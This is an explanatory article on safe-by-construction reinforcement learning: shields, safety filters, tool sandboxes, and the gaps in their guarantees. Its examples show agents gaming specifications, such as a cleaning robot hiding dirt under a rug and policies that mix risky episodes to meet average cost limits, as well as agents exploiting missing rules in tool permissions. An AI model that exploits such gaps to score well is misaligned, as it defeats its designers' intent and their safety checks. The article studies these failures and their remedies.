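# How learning agents exploit the limits of safe-by-construction designs

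## What makes an agent safe by construction, and what does the guarantee leave open?

An agent is safe by construction if its design guarantees that everything it can do satisfies a stated safety property, provided the designers' assumptions hold. The idea comes from control engineering and from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically how a program or machine will behave. Researchers now apply it to agents that learn, including drones, robots, cars, and language models that operate software tools.

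A learning agent improves by trying things, and some things are too dangerous to try even once. If the designer removes those options beforehand, nobody has to trust the agent to avoid them. Yet partly because of how they learn, agents inside such limits still reach results that nobody wanted, often without breaking a rule.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by scoring what it does. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent observes the state of its environment (such as a robot's position and what it is carrying), takes an action, and then observes the new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. Training repeats this cycle many thousands of times and shifts the policy towards actions that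 led to more reward. It usually aims to maximise the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where each r is a reward and the discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to explore by taking actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An unrestricted learner may therefore drive off a cliff many times before it learns to brake.

Somebody also has to choose the agent's reward. What the designer wants (the true reward) is often hard to measure, so the agent trains on a stand-in (the proxy reward). Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example in which the two differ. A cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin one piece at a time, or throw a rug over it. The proxy reward uses a cheap sensor to count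 cells that do not look dirty, while the true reward counts pieces of dirt that reach the bin. Osei trained a standard neural-network learner on the proxy reward for 500 episodes. The trained agent covered dirt twice and delivered none, scoring 23 out of a possible 24 on the proxy reward and 0 on the true reward.

This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by the time of *Specification gaming* (2020). In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block over. Many writers call the same thing reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for exploits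 learned in training and studies specification gaming in models already in use.

### Ways to restrict a learner

A designer who cannot repair the reward can try to limit the agent. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) formulates the restricted problem as maximizing return, as usual, but only over policies that meet the constraint. These policies form the restricted policy class, and methods differ in how they define it.

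The crudest method is to remove one of the agent's actions. Suppose Osei's robot could no longer use the rug. It could still raise the sensor's count by picking up dirt and holding on to it, but it carries only one piece at a time, so it would have to deliver that piece to the bin before picking up another. The proxy could therefore exceed the true reward by at most one piece. Removing the action works well here because of the carrying limit, which is a feature of the grid and unrelated to the sensor.

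An action that is harmless in one state may be fatal in another, so a fixed set of allowed actions is often too crude. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, proposed a shield, a component derived from a formal model that blocks or replaces unsafe actions while the agent runs. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions for the current state before it chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe action. If the agent collects the reward for the substitute, it has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield running after training ends. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods of this family on a simulated pendulum and a quadrotor. All of them kept the system safe, and adding a small penalty each time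 the safety check intervened improved training.

Control engineers developed a similar device, the safety filter, for systems such as motors and steering. It changes a proposed control input as little as possible while keeping the system in a safe set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts as a fallback policy known to keep the system safe, a monitor that checks each proposed action, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters hand control to the fallback only at the boundary of the safe set. Others solve a small optimisation problem at every control cycle to find the nearest acceptable input.

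Limits on expected cost are looser. The designer attaches a cost to bad events and requires the average total per episode to stay below a threshold. This restricts which policies the agent may use, but it doesn't make any single episode safe, and some can be very bad. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can go left as often as it likes, gaining one unit of reward and one of damage each time, and then go right to stop. Under a hard limit of five units of damage, the best policy goes left exactly five times. Under an average limit of five, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step, so one episode in six brings no damage and almost as many bring ten units or more. Agents that learn under an average limit can also exceed it during training.

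For language models that act through software, the usual restriction is a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, plus a list of permitted tools. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) assigns each agent to a tier. A read-only agent can open and search files, a "scribe" can also write within declared folders, and higher tiers get the command line. *Agentao* (2026) describes a system that also decides whether to allow each proposed tool call, deny it, or hold it until someone confirms it.

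### A shield on nine cells

The easiest way to understand a shield is to compute one. The drone on the grid below moves one cell north, south, east or west and cannot leave the map. In the middle cell, 2B, a gust may carry it north whatever move it picks.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | | forbidden | |
| **B** | start | gusts | goal |
| **A** | | | |

The safety property is "never be in 2C". In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, this is written G ¬2C, where G means "always" and ¬ means "not".

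The abstract model consists of the map, the four moves and the gust. It leaves out the battery, the parcel and even the goal, because none of them is relevant to the property. It also contains no probabilities. The gust may blow or not, and the calculation always assumes whichever is worse.

The calculation works backwards from the forbidden cell. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 overview in the *Communications of the ACM*, gives the procedure: start with the set of unsafe states, add every state from which the environment can force the agent into the set, and repeat until nothing changes. Here the set starts as {2C}. The first pass adds 2B, since every move from there can end in 2C. The second pass adds nothing, because each of the other seven cells has at least one move to another of the seven. Those seven cells are the winning region, from which the drone can stay safe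 forever.

The safe actions are the moves that stay inside the region. They are north and south from 1B (the start) and 3B, east and west from 2A, and only south from 1C and 3C. Both moves from each bottom corner are safe.

So the shield blocks the move east into 2B from the start, even though 2B was not declared forbidden. A check that looked only at the next cell would let the drone into 2B, where it would have no safe move. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the basic problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no constraint now can lead to a state where failure is unavoidable. With the shield on, the drone has to learn the four-move route through the bottom row instead of the two-move route through the gust.

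On larger grids, the restriction can also help the learner. In one demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone might chase it. The shielded learner never collided and converged much faster than the unshielded one.

### What the proof covers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give such guarantees a general form: a verifier shows that the system satisfies a safety specification relative to a model of the world. Spelled out, the argument is a chain of inclusions. For every policy π in the restricted class,

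runs(world, π) ⊆ runs(model, π) ⊆ property ⊆ what the designer meant.

No permitted policy can do harm, however the agent learned it, if three conditions hold: the model allows for everything that can happen in reality, everything the model allows for satisfies the property, and everything that satisfies the property is acceptable. The proof establishes only the second condition. Alshiekh and colleagues state in their correctness argument that a run can violate the specification only after it has done something the model ruled out.

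The places where the guarantee ends and an assumption begins are its seams. Four of them matter for learning agents.

One gap is between the proved property and what the designers intended. On the nine-cell grid, a drone that shuttles between 1A and 1B until its battery dies satisfies "never be in 2C". Designers sometimes weaken the property on purpose because nobody can prove the stronger version. Krasowski and colleagues note that in practice the property is often only "legal" safety, which does not count an unavoidable crash caused by someone else as unsafe. For tool-using agents, the gap is usually a forgotten condition. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a permission checker whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, but they state that if a requirement is absent from the policy, "the monitor cannot enforce the missing rule". *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example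 of a list that permits the tool send_money but does not restrict the recipient.

Another gap lies between the model and the world. If gusts also reach cell 2A but the model omits them, the shield will let the drone fly into them. A shield can keep a drone out of any state marked "collision", but the drone can still hit a building that its vision system fails to recognise. In the standard construction, when observations contradict the model, Alshiekh and colleagues count the resulting state as a win for the agent, on the ground that a shield need only work in worlds that fit the model. From then on, the shield blocks nothing. In their lecture slides, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice". A designer can add a fallback such as braking or landing, but the proof does not cover what happens next.

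The guarantee can also fail to cover what happens between decisions. The grid model includes only the drone's position at each step, but a real vehicle keeps moving between steps. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, with a filter that runs ten times a second, covers three metres between checks. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs beyond a correct calculation, including fresh state estimates, met deadlines and enough lead time for sensing and switching delays. These problems are worth separating from errors in the model because the system can misbehave between checks even when the model is right at every check.

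The last gap in the guarantee is that a shield can permit actions one at a time that together carry too much risk. The grid shield avoids this problem for the property it enforces, because it looks arbitrarily far ahead and tolerates no risk, but shields that tolerate a little risk do not. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that must keep the probability of disaster within four steps to at most 0.1, a requirement that any policy meets if it takes a risky action B no more than once. A shield that checks at each step only whether the agent could still meet the requirement by behaving well from then on will permit B every time. If each B carries a risk of one in ten, four in a row carry a risk of 34 per cent. The designer can have the shield track past risks, but such schemes are hard to compute and tend to be conservative. Banning B outright works in this example,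 but in general such bans can leave the agent with no permitted action.

Tool permissions fail in the same way even without probability. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent has permission to delete object B once and object A once, and the system searches its permissions in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. The agent can now delete A twice, each time with a valid permission. If it deletes A first, it can no longer delete B, because that uses up the widened permission.

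### Why training finds the seams

Training optimizes for the highest score within the restricted class of policies, whether or not the resulting policy is the one the designer intended. If a policy that exploits a gap in the safety guarantee scores higher than the intended one, training that works correctly moves the agent towards it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

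The intended policy may not even score higher on the proxy than one that exploits it. Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The one that covered all the dirt it stood on averaged 24.0 on the proxy, and the intended one averaged 23.9. Covering dirt is also a single action that a learner will find by chance, whereas delivering it takes a chain of moves in the right order. Osei's network, which had two layers of 128 units, needed no concept of cheating to learn to cover dirt.

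Shields leave such routes open by design. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that theirs interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if it could lead to a violation in some world consistent with the model. This helps performance, but it leaves available everything the designer failed to rule out. When safer behaviour earns less reward, the best permitted policy usually sits right at the limit of what the shield allows, so reward tends to draw the agent there. That is also where a small error in the model or a short delay does the most damage. In a second drone demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the unshielded agent took the shortest and narrowest passage between buildings. Agents whose shields allowed a risk of 3 or 5 per cent used the passage too, keeping only slightly further from the walls. A restriction that held for one learner is also poor evidence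 that it will hold for a stronger one because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a strong algorithm may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would have missed.

Omitting a single rule from a safety specification can leave a learner free to cause damage that the rule would have prevented. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a learner that controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield computed from these rules refuses to open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at up to two litres a second could then reach the limit. Without the three-second rule, a shield would still provably keep the tank from overflowing or running dry. But Alechina and Logan observe that closing the valve as soon as possible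 may be more energy-efficient, and a learner that discovers this is free to open and shut the valve every second until it wears out.

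## How can switching between permitted actions achieve what no single permitted action does?

A valve that can only be open or shut delivers half its full flow on average if it is open half the time. A designer who allows a learner only those two settings therefore in effect allows every setting between them, provided the learner can switch fast enough. Whether this matters depends on why the designer excluded the intermediate settings. Such switching is common because training tends to push agents towards extreme settings anyway.

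### Why the best action is often an extreme one

Suppose a trolley on a straight track must go from rest at one point to rest at another as quickly as possible, and its motor can apply any force from −1 to +1. The fastest way is to accelerate at full force to the midpoint and then brake at full force, since using less force at any moment would make the trip longer. Control theorists call this bang-bang control, because the force is always at one limit or the other.

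Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard theorem of control theory, explains when this happens. Let s be the state and a the action, and suppose the state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, so that the action enters linearly. The aim is to maximise the total over time of r(s) − c(a), where r(s) is the reward for being in a state and c(a) is the cost of acting. The theorem uses an extra quantity p, the costate, which measures how much a small change in the state now would add to the rest of the total. At every moment, the optimal action maximises

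r(s) − c(a) + p·(f(s) + g(s)a).

Only two of these terms contain a. Write σ for p·g(s), the value of pushing slightly harder. If acting costs nothing, the best action is the one that maximises σa, which is a straight line in a, and a straight line over an interval is highest at one of its ends. The best action is therefore −1 when σ is negative and +1 when σ is positive, however small σ is. Costs bend the line:

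| Cost of the action | Expression to maximise | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| None | σa | −1 or +1, according to the sign of σ |
| Fuel (the size of a) | σa minus the size of a | 0 while σ is between −1 and 1, otherwise the limit on σ's side |
| Energy (a²) | σa − a² | σ/2, or the nearest limit if σ/2 is out of range |

A fuel penalty adds coasting to the two extremes ("bang-off-bang" control), and only the energy penalty generally favours moderate actions. When actions carry no penalty, narrowing the permitted forces to between −½ and +½ still leaves the best action at a limit, either −½ or +½.

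When σ is exactly zero, the first rule doesn't determine the best action. If σ stays at zero for a while, the best action may lie between the two extremes, and an agent that can only choose the extremes has to approximate it by switching between them.

Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used this theory to explain why trained agents so often choose actions at the limits of their range. An ordinary policy for a simulated robot draws each motor command from a bell curve over the whole range. To test how much the intermediate actions mattered, Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted coin toss between each motor's minimum and maximum. They did this with four learning algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2, which learns a model of its surroundings from images) on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection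 of simulated control problems. The tasks included swinging up a pole on a cart, spinning an object with a finger, and making simulated bodies such as a cheetah, a dog and a humanoid walk or run.

The coin-toss policies roughly matched the ordinary ones on most tasks but did worse where the reward included a penalty for effort. On the cart, for example, they swung the pole up and balanced it but kept incurring the penalty because they could not make small corrections. With extreme actions, SAC also did worse on the cart tasks, and DreamerV2 did worse on the finger task. The ordinary policies mostly chose extreme actions even when they were free to choose others, especially on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. When Seyde and colleagues trained coin-toss policies to copy ordinary ones, the copies did well on every task except the humanoid.

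Such crude policies work partly because a heavy limb cannot follow a command that flips many times a second. The limb responds to something close to the average command, so Seyde and colleagues compare the robot's body to a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and smooths out fast ones. The simulated motors also never wear out, so a benchmark that measures only the reward does not show that the same policy could damage a real machine.

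### Producing an average by switching

Chattering, or very rapid switching, uses this smoothing to get round a restriction. Suppose the trolley weighs one kilogram and its motor can push only with a force of +1 or −1 newton. If it pushes forward 75 per cent of the time and backward 25 per cent, the average force is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 newtons. With a cycle of a tenth of a second, the trolley gains 0.05 metres per second in each cycle, the same as under a steady force of 0.5 newtons. Within each cycle, its speed differs from the steady case by at most 0.0375 metres per second, and a cycle ten times shorter makes that maximum difference ten times smaller.

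The general result is the Filippov–Ważewski relaxation theorem. *A Relaxation Theorem for Differential Inclusions with Applications to Stability Properties* states it for any path that a system could follow if it were free to average the effects of its permitted actions. Over any finite stretch of time, the system can stay as close as desired to that path, from the same starting point, using only the permitted actions themselves. The effects must not change too abruptly from one state to the next, a condition that most physical models meet. *Periodic solutions for a class of evolution inclusions* (2018) explains a related result, the bang-bang principle, by which switching between only the extreme controls can bring a system as close as desired to any state that it could reach with the full range.

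Engineers deliberately switch between settings to approximate a desired average, since many devices have only a few settings. One method, sum-up rounding, tracks how far each setting's use has fallen behind its share of that average and applies the setting that is furthest behind. *Fast Switching in Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control* (2024) bounds the resulting error in the state by a multiple of the accumulated gap between the desired and actual inputs. Faster switching keeps that gap small.

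The theorem also implies that removing actions from the middle of a range barely limits what an agent can achieve in the long run. If a designer permits −1 and +1 but nothing between them, an agent that switches fast enough can still produce every average from −1 to +1. Removing everything above 0.5 does limit the agent, because no mixture of smaller forces averages more than 0.5. Whether a gap in the middle is harmless depends on the purpose of the restriction. If the designer banned half-open valves because they erode, flipping a valve between open and shut respects that purpose, though the valve may wear out in another way. If the ban was meant to prevent half flow, it fails, because the flipping valve can still produce half flow on average.

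Limits on duration have the same weakness. Suppose a designer tries to prevent a pump from overfilling a vessel by letting it run for at most one second at a time, with a pause of 0.1 seconds between bursts. The pump's duty cycle, the share of the time it is running, can still reach 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. Each burst is permitted and delivers very little, but together they come close to continuous flow.

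Switching between actions imitates a steady intermediate action well only for effects that add up in proportion to the action. A motor's heat grows roughly with the square of its force. Holding a force of 0.5 therefore produces a quarter of the heat of full force, while switching between +1 and −1 to get the same average force produces full heat throughout, four times as much. A designer who checked only the trolley's movement would not notice the extra heat until the motor failed.

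Small deviations can also accumulate. Suppose the trolley should stand still on a mark, and a second quantity grows at a rate equal to its own value plus the trolley's distance from the mark. With no force, the distance and the second quantity both stay at zero forever. With only +1 and −1 available, the trolley has to move slightly, so the second quantity rises above zero and then grows exponentially. Faster switching can delay this growth past any chosen time but cannot prevent it, which is why the theorem covers only finite periods.

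Limits on states are harder to get round than limits on actions. Switching produces small wobbles, and a path that runs exactly along a wall has no room for them because half would go through the wall. According to *Sufficient conditions for the absence of relaxation gaps in state-constrained optimal control* (2025), the averaging result still holds if, at every point on the boundary, some permitted motion points inward, which lets the wobbling happen just inside the wall. Without such a condition, a gap can remain between what true averages achieve and what switching achieves. Either way, switching does not carry an agent into a state that a sound shield has ruled out, so the drone on the nine-cell grid cannot enter the gusty cell by alternating quickly between two safe moves.

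### When switching is the best plan anyway

In these examples, the agent switches because somebody removed the intermediate settings. In Fuller's problem, the classic case of chattering, the best plan is to switch infinitely often even though every setting is available.

The trolley can now apply any force from −1 to +1 and has to come to rest on a mark. The penalty is the square of its distance from the mark, added up over time. *Regularization of chattering phenomena via bounded variation controls* (Caponigro, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2013) describes the unique solution. The trolley alternates between full force one way and full force the other, and the switches get closer together in time until it arrives. Because speed isn't penalized, the trolley does best to approach the mark fast and overshoot it a little. It then faces the same problem on a smaller scale, so it overshoots again.

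In the version of the problem with no deadline, each interval lasts about 24 per cent as long as the one before. If one interval lasts a second, it and the infinitely many after it take about 1.32 seconds in total, and ten switches later the intervals are shorter than a microsecond. *Finsler and sub-Finsler geodesics with chattering* (2025) notes that every optimal path in this problem chatters except the one that starts at rest on the mark and stays there. A real controller cannot switch infinitely often in a finite time, because it can only switch when its clock ticks, but in a formal model an infinite series of events like this can stop modelled time from advancing (Zeno behaviour).

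Caponigro and colleagues cite a theorem suggesting that the chattering in Fuller's problem is not just a product of its symmetry. Within a broad class of problems with a single control, the ones with chattering solutions form an open set, so any problem close enough to a chattering one also chatters.

The gain from switching may be tiny. *Chattering Phenomena in Time-Optimal Control for High-Order Chain-of-Integrator Systems* (2024) computes the fastest way to move a system between two positions under limits on its speed, acceleration and similar quantities. The optimal path, which chatters, takes 12.6645 units of time, while an existing method takes 12.6667, a difference of less than one part in 5,000. A person would ignore this difference, but it still counts for an optimiser that minimises only time. Because the difference is so small, a very slight penalty for switching should be enough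 to remove the advantage of chattering.

### Controllers that are safe separately and unstable together

Switching can also produce far worse outcomes than any single permitted action would. Suppose two quantities, x and y, each decay at a rate of 1 per second on their own. Mode A also adds 10y per second to x, while mode B adds 10x per second to y. Each mode is stable because one quantity decays without input from the other, and the other then decays too. A designer who certifies the modes separately will approve both.

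If an agent alternates rapidly between the two modes, spending half the time in each, the averaging argument implies that the system behaves as if each quantity fed the other with a strength of 5. The sum of x and y then grows at a rate of 5 − 1 = 4 per second, multiplying by about 55 every second. Slower alternation restores stability because x and y have time to decay in each mode before the agent switches. In this example, each turn has to last at least about 3.6 seconds.

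Control engineers have long known that switching between modes can destabilise a system even when each mode is stable on its own. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) describes this effect and notes that some switching patterns can also stabilise a system whose modes are all unstable. The usual way to prevent the instability is to set a minimum dwell time, which requires the system to stay in each mode for a certain period before it switches again.

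*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) calculates how much time an agent must leave, on average, between switches from one control architecture to another to remain stable, even when each architecture is stabilising by itself. A switch can multiply a disturbance by a factor of up to ν, and between switches the disturbance decays at a rate γ. The disturbance dies out if the average time between switches exceeds ln ν/γ, which was 1.30 seconds for the system studied. In the experiment, stability broke down at around 1.2 seconds, close to the prediction. Delays raised the threshold, so an average time between switches that is long enough with fast communication may be too short with slow communication. Approving each controller separately therefore does not guarantee stability when a learner chooses when to switch between them.

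### The same average from a coin toss

An agent can also average its actions by choosing among them at random, which is mathematically close to switching between them over time. The chattering lemma, which appears in *The strict and relaxed stochastic maximum principle for optimal control* (2008), shows that a policy that spreads probability over several actions at every moment is the limit of policies that switch between definite actions.

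Averaging over chance matters most when the designer limits expected cost. The formal setting is a constrained Markov decision process, which adds such a limit, or budget, to an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per episode and there are two policies. The safe one earns a reward of 1 at no cost, and the risky one earns 10 at a cost of 1. The risky policy exceeds the budget, so an agent that must always use the same policy earns 1.

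An agent that may randomise can use the risky policy with probability q and the safe one otherwise. Its expected reward is 1 + 9q and its expected cost is q. The budget allows q to be at most 0.1, so on average the agent can take the risk in one episode out of ten and earn 1.9 per episode, nearly twice the safe policy's reward of 1. It could get the same average without randomising by running the risky policy in every tenth episode.

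Mixtures like this are the normal solution. If each policy is a point on a chart of reward against cost, mixing two policies can reach any point on the line between them, and the best permitted point is usually where such a line crosses the budget. With one budget and finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy needs to mix at most two deterministic policies.

Whether the mixture defeats the designer's purpose depends on what the cost stands for. Suppose a moderate policy is also available, which earns 1.5 at a cost of exactly 0.1 in every episode. If the cost measures damage to a drone, the moderate policy scratches the paint on every flight, while the mixture wrecks the drone on one flight in ten and does no damage on the others. Both meet the budget, but the mixture earns more, so training will favour it despite the wrecks. If the cost is a factory's emissions and only the yearly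 total matters, the mixture is a good solution.

### Jitter that earns nothing

Trained agents often switch rapidly for no benefit at all. The commands to a robot's motors flicker, or a simulated car keeps changing its mind between accelerating and braking, although the situation has barely changed. Engineers call this jitter or action oscillation. It wears out machinery just as deliberate-looking chattering does, but it is a defect in the policy and no sign of specification gaming. (A safety filter can add rapid switching of its own at the boundary it guards.)

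Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021) listed several likely causes of action oscillation in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*. A neural network only approximates the best policy, so nearly identical states can produce different actions. Noise and incomplete observations also contribute, as do training methods such as SAC that reward varied actions to encourage exploration. In the Atari game Pong, for example, a well-trained agent often shook its bat up and down unnecessarily.

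Chen and colleagues added a component that decides at each step how strongly to favour repeating the previous action. On four simulated driving tasks and four Atari games, it reduced the share of steps on which the action changed with almost no loss of score, which suggests that the switching it removed contributed little. They also proved that some setting of the component always makes a policy at least as smooth and at least as rewarding as before, but turning the component off already meets that condition, so the evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

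Later measurements support this diagnosis. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, attribute jitter to policies that overreact to small changes in the state. They train the policy to choose actions close to those it would have predicted a step earlier, and penalise sudden changes in the trend of its actions. With the PPO algorithm, this reduced a measure of high-frequency movement by an average of 43.3 per cent across six simulated tasks. Average return rose on some tasks, for example from 2,654 to 3,128 for a two-legged walker. In a separate simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, the average miss shrank from 0.90 to 0.62 centimetres. If the jitter had been an exploit, reducing it should have made performance worse.

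Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, measured jitter on a real robot arm. They trained policies in simulation to reach for targets, under many settings for the stiffness and damping of the arm's joints, then ran them on the arm without further training. They counted a run as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's speed exceeded 0.04 radians per second in the last two seconds. This threshold clearly separated the runs that settled, where the typical figure was 0.001, from those that did not, where it was 0.675. The failure rate fell from 21.8 per cent when the policies issued 100 commands a second to 5.0 per cent at 10, with most of the improvement between 50 and 20.

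The likely cause was again unrelated to reward. The joint controllers were stable when they received smooth commands, and the shaking appeared only when the learned policy sent the commands. Bronars and colleagues suggest that the policy reacts to noise or to physical effects missing from the simulator, and that stiff joints turn each reaction into a large movement, which takes the arm further from the conditions it was trained in. With more time between commands, the joints settle before the policy can react again.

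Rapid changes between commands sometimes improve performance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Athena-WBC*, trained an 80-kilogram humanoid robot to copy recorded human movements. The usual reward for this task includes penalties for effort and abrupt changes. When they removed those penalties, the success rate on unseen movements rose from 98.18 to 99.46 per cent, and on a harder set from 91.81 to 95.33 per cent. The action rate, which measures how much the commands change from one step to the next, rose from 0.54 to 1.46, and they judged the resulting policy unfit for use on a real robot. Some of the extra switching was probably legitimate, because a kick or a quick turn needs sudden force, but the reward no longer discouraged the rest.

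A designer who sees rapid switching can therefore suppress it and see whether the training score drops. If it doesn't, the switching was probably jitter, and smoothing it out will cause little loss. If it does, the switching was earning reward, and the designer has to work out whether it was a skill the task requires or the agent's way of getting around a limit.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is a minimum dwell time, which requires the agent to hold each action for a set period. This is the remedy that prevents the instability of alternating modes, but it only makes averaging a less accurate imitation of a steady action. If the trolley has to hold each force for at least one second, it can still average 0.5 by pushing forward for three seconds and backward for one, though its speed now strays by up to 1.5 metres per second from what a steady force of 0.5 would produce.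 *An Efficient MPC Algorithm For Switched Systems with Minimum Dwell Time Constraints* (2020) finds more generally that the bound on the averaging error grows in proportion to the dwell time, and that a finer time grid does not remove it.

A dwell time limits the pump only if the designer chooses the right one. A compulsory pause of one second brings the duty cycle down to 50 per cent, and a pause of nine seconds brings it down to 10 per cent. But a system that has to wait before switching will sometimes have to wait in an emergency, and a shield has to allow for that in advance, as the one for the hot-water tank did. Issuing fewer commands per second, as Bronars and colleagues did, has a similar drawback because it makes timing coarser. Chen and colleagues also tried letting agents choose to repeat an action for two, four or eight steps. This reduced oscillation, but the agents scored lower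 than those with the inertia component after the same amount of training.

Penalizing each switch still lets the agent react when the benefit outweighs the penalty. Caponigro and colleagues add to the objective a small weight ε times the total variation of the control, which for an on-off control is proportional to the number of switches. Infinitely many switches would then incur an infinite penalty, so the best plan no longer chatters. They prove that the loss on the original objective goes to zero as ε does. In the many problems where the gaps between switching times shrink exponentially, as in Fuller's, the loss shrinks almost in proportion to ε.

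That result concerns the exact optimum, which a learner may not find. Chen and colleagues tried penalizing each change of action by 0.05. This reduced oscillation in a task where a car overtakes on a two-way road, but it backfired at an intersection, where rewards are rare. They suspect that the penalty led the agents to a poor solution before the agents had found the real reward.

The right penalty for switching can also be hard to set. If the pump earns one point for each second it runs and loses k points each time it switches on or off, a one-second burst earns 1 − 2k points. Setting k to 0.5 removes the gain from repeated bursts, but also from a single burst, which the designer may well want. To discourage only repeated bursts, the penalty would have to rise with the number of recent switches. Penalizing switches does not prevent every kind of repetition. In a problem that Robbins studied,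 the best path touches the edge of the permitted region infinitely many times while the control varies smoothly, so Caponigro and colleagues had to penalize contacts with the edge instead.

Penalties on large or abrupt actions reduce bang-bang behaviour, as predicted in the energy row of the table, but they also change what the agent is learning to do. Seyde and colleagues found that such penalties made a simulated quadruped's movements smoother but only slightly more robust, and lowered its score on the original task. When rewards were rare, a penalty on effort could prevent learning completely. Ordinary agents learned to avoid the penalty by barely moving and never discovered the reward. Agents restricted to full force still solved the tasks because they could not reduce their effort.

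It may help to smooth the policy during training and leave the reward unchanged. Jiang and colleagues did this for the expert policies from which they built their final controller. That controller reached success rates of 99.26 and 94.89 per cent with an action rate of 1.03, keeping most of the benefit of dropping the penalties with less of the flicker. They also changed other parts of the training, so it is unclear how much the smoothing contributed. Smoothing may also reduce performance. On a one-legged hopping task, the average return fell from 2,902 to 2,691 with Kwak and Hwang's method. They attribute the drop to too much smoothing where the robot needed to react fast, but the returns varied so widely that the difference could be chance.

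None of these measures limits the total, which was the designer's real concern with the pump, but a cap on cumulative effect does. If the pump may run for no more than six seconds in any 60-second period, its duty cycle over that period cannot exceed 10 per cent, however it divides up the time. The cap must cover every 60-second period, whenever it starts, because if the count restarted each minute, the pump could run for the last six seconds of one minute and the first six of the next, twelve seconds in a row.

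A cumulative cap requires the shield to track past actions, which makes its calculations larger, and the learner needs the same information to plan around the cap. An agent that has used up its allowance also has nothing left for unexpected needs. The cap also doesn't protect anything the designer did not count. For example, a limit on the trolley's net force over time would permit the switching between +1 and −1 as if it were a steady 0.5, even though the switching produces four times as much heat in the motor.

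The counterpart for averaging over chance is to apply the cost limit to each episode separately. With a limit of 0.1 in every episode, the agent can no longer offset one wreck with nine clean flights. It has to use the moderate policy, and its reward falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Without a moderate policy, the reward would fall to 1.

The larger difficulty is that bad luck alone can break a limit that applies to every episode. Suppose that even the safest policy has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, which counts as 1 toward the limit. Then no policy can guarantee staying within a limit of 0.1 in every episode, although any sensible policy easily stays within it on average. The designer therefore has to accept some small probability of exceeding the limit, and an agent can use that allowance for whatever earns the most reward.

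## Why do safety filters fail or chatter at the boundary they guard?

A safety filter can also cause rapid switching itself. If it checks the system too rarely, or if the formula that defines its safe set is unsuitable, it can drive the system back and forth at the edge of that set or let it leave. These failures don't require a clever learner, since a controller that pushes steadily in one direction also triggers them. Learners that train with a filter may also come to rely on it.

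### How a barrier function limits an action

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, which assigns a number h to every state of the system. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter permits an action only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all. If the condition holds at every instant, h after t seconds is at least e^(−αt) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative. A function h qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state offers at least one action that meets the condition.

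When a controller proposes an action u₀ that breaks the condition, the filter finds the closest action that meets it by solving this problem at every check:

minimise |u − u₀|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact solution for a robot whose controller sets its velocity directly. If the proposed velocity meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds just enough velocity, in the direction in which h increases fastest, to meet the condition. Suppose the robot is half a metre from a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and α is 2 per second. The robot may then approach the wall at no more than 1 metre per second. If the controller proposes 3 metres per second towards the wall and 1 along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

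### What happens between two checks

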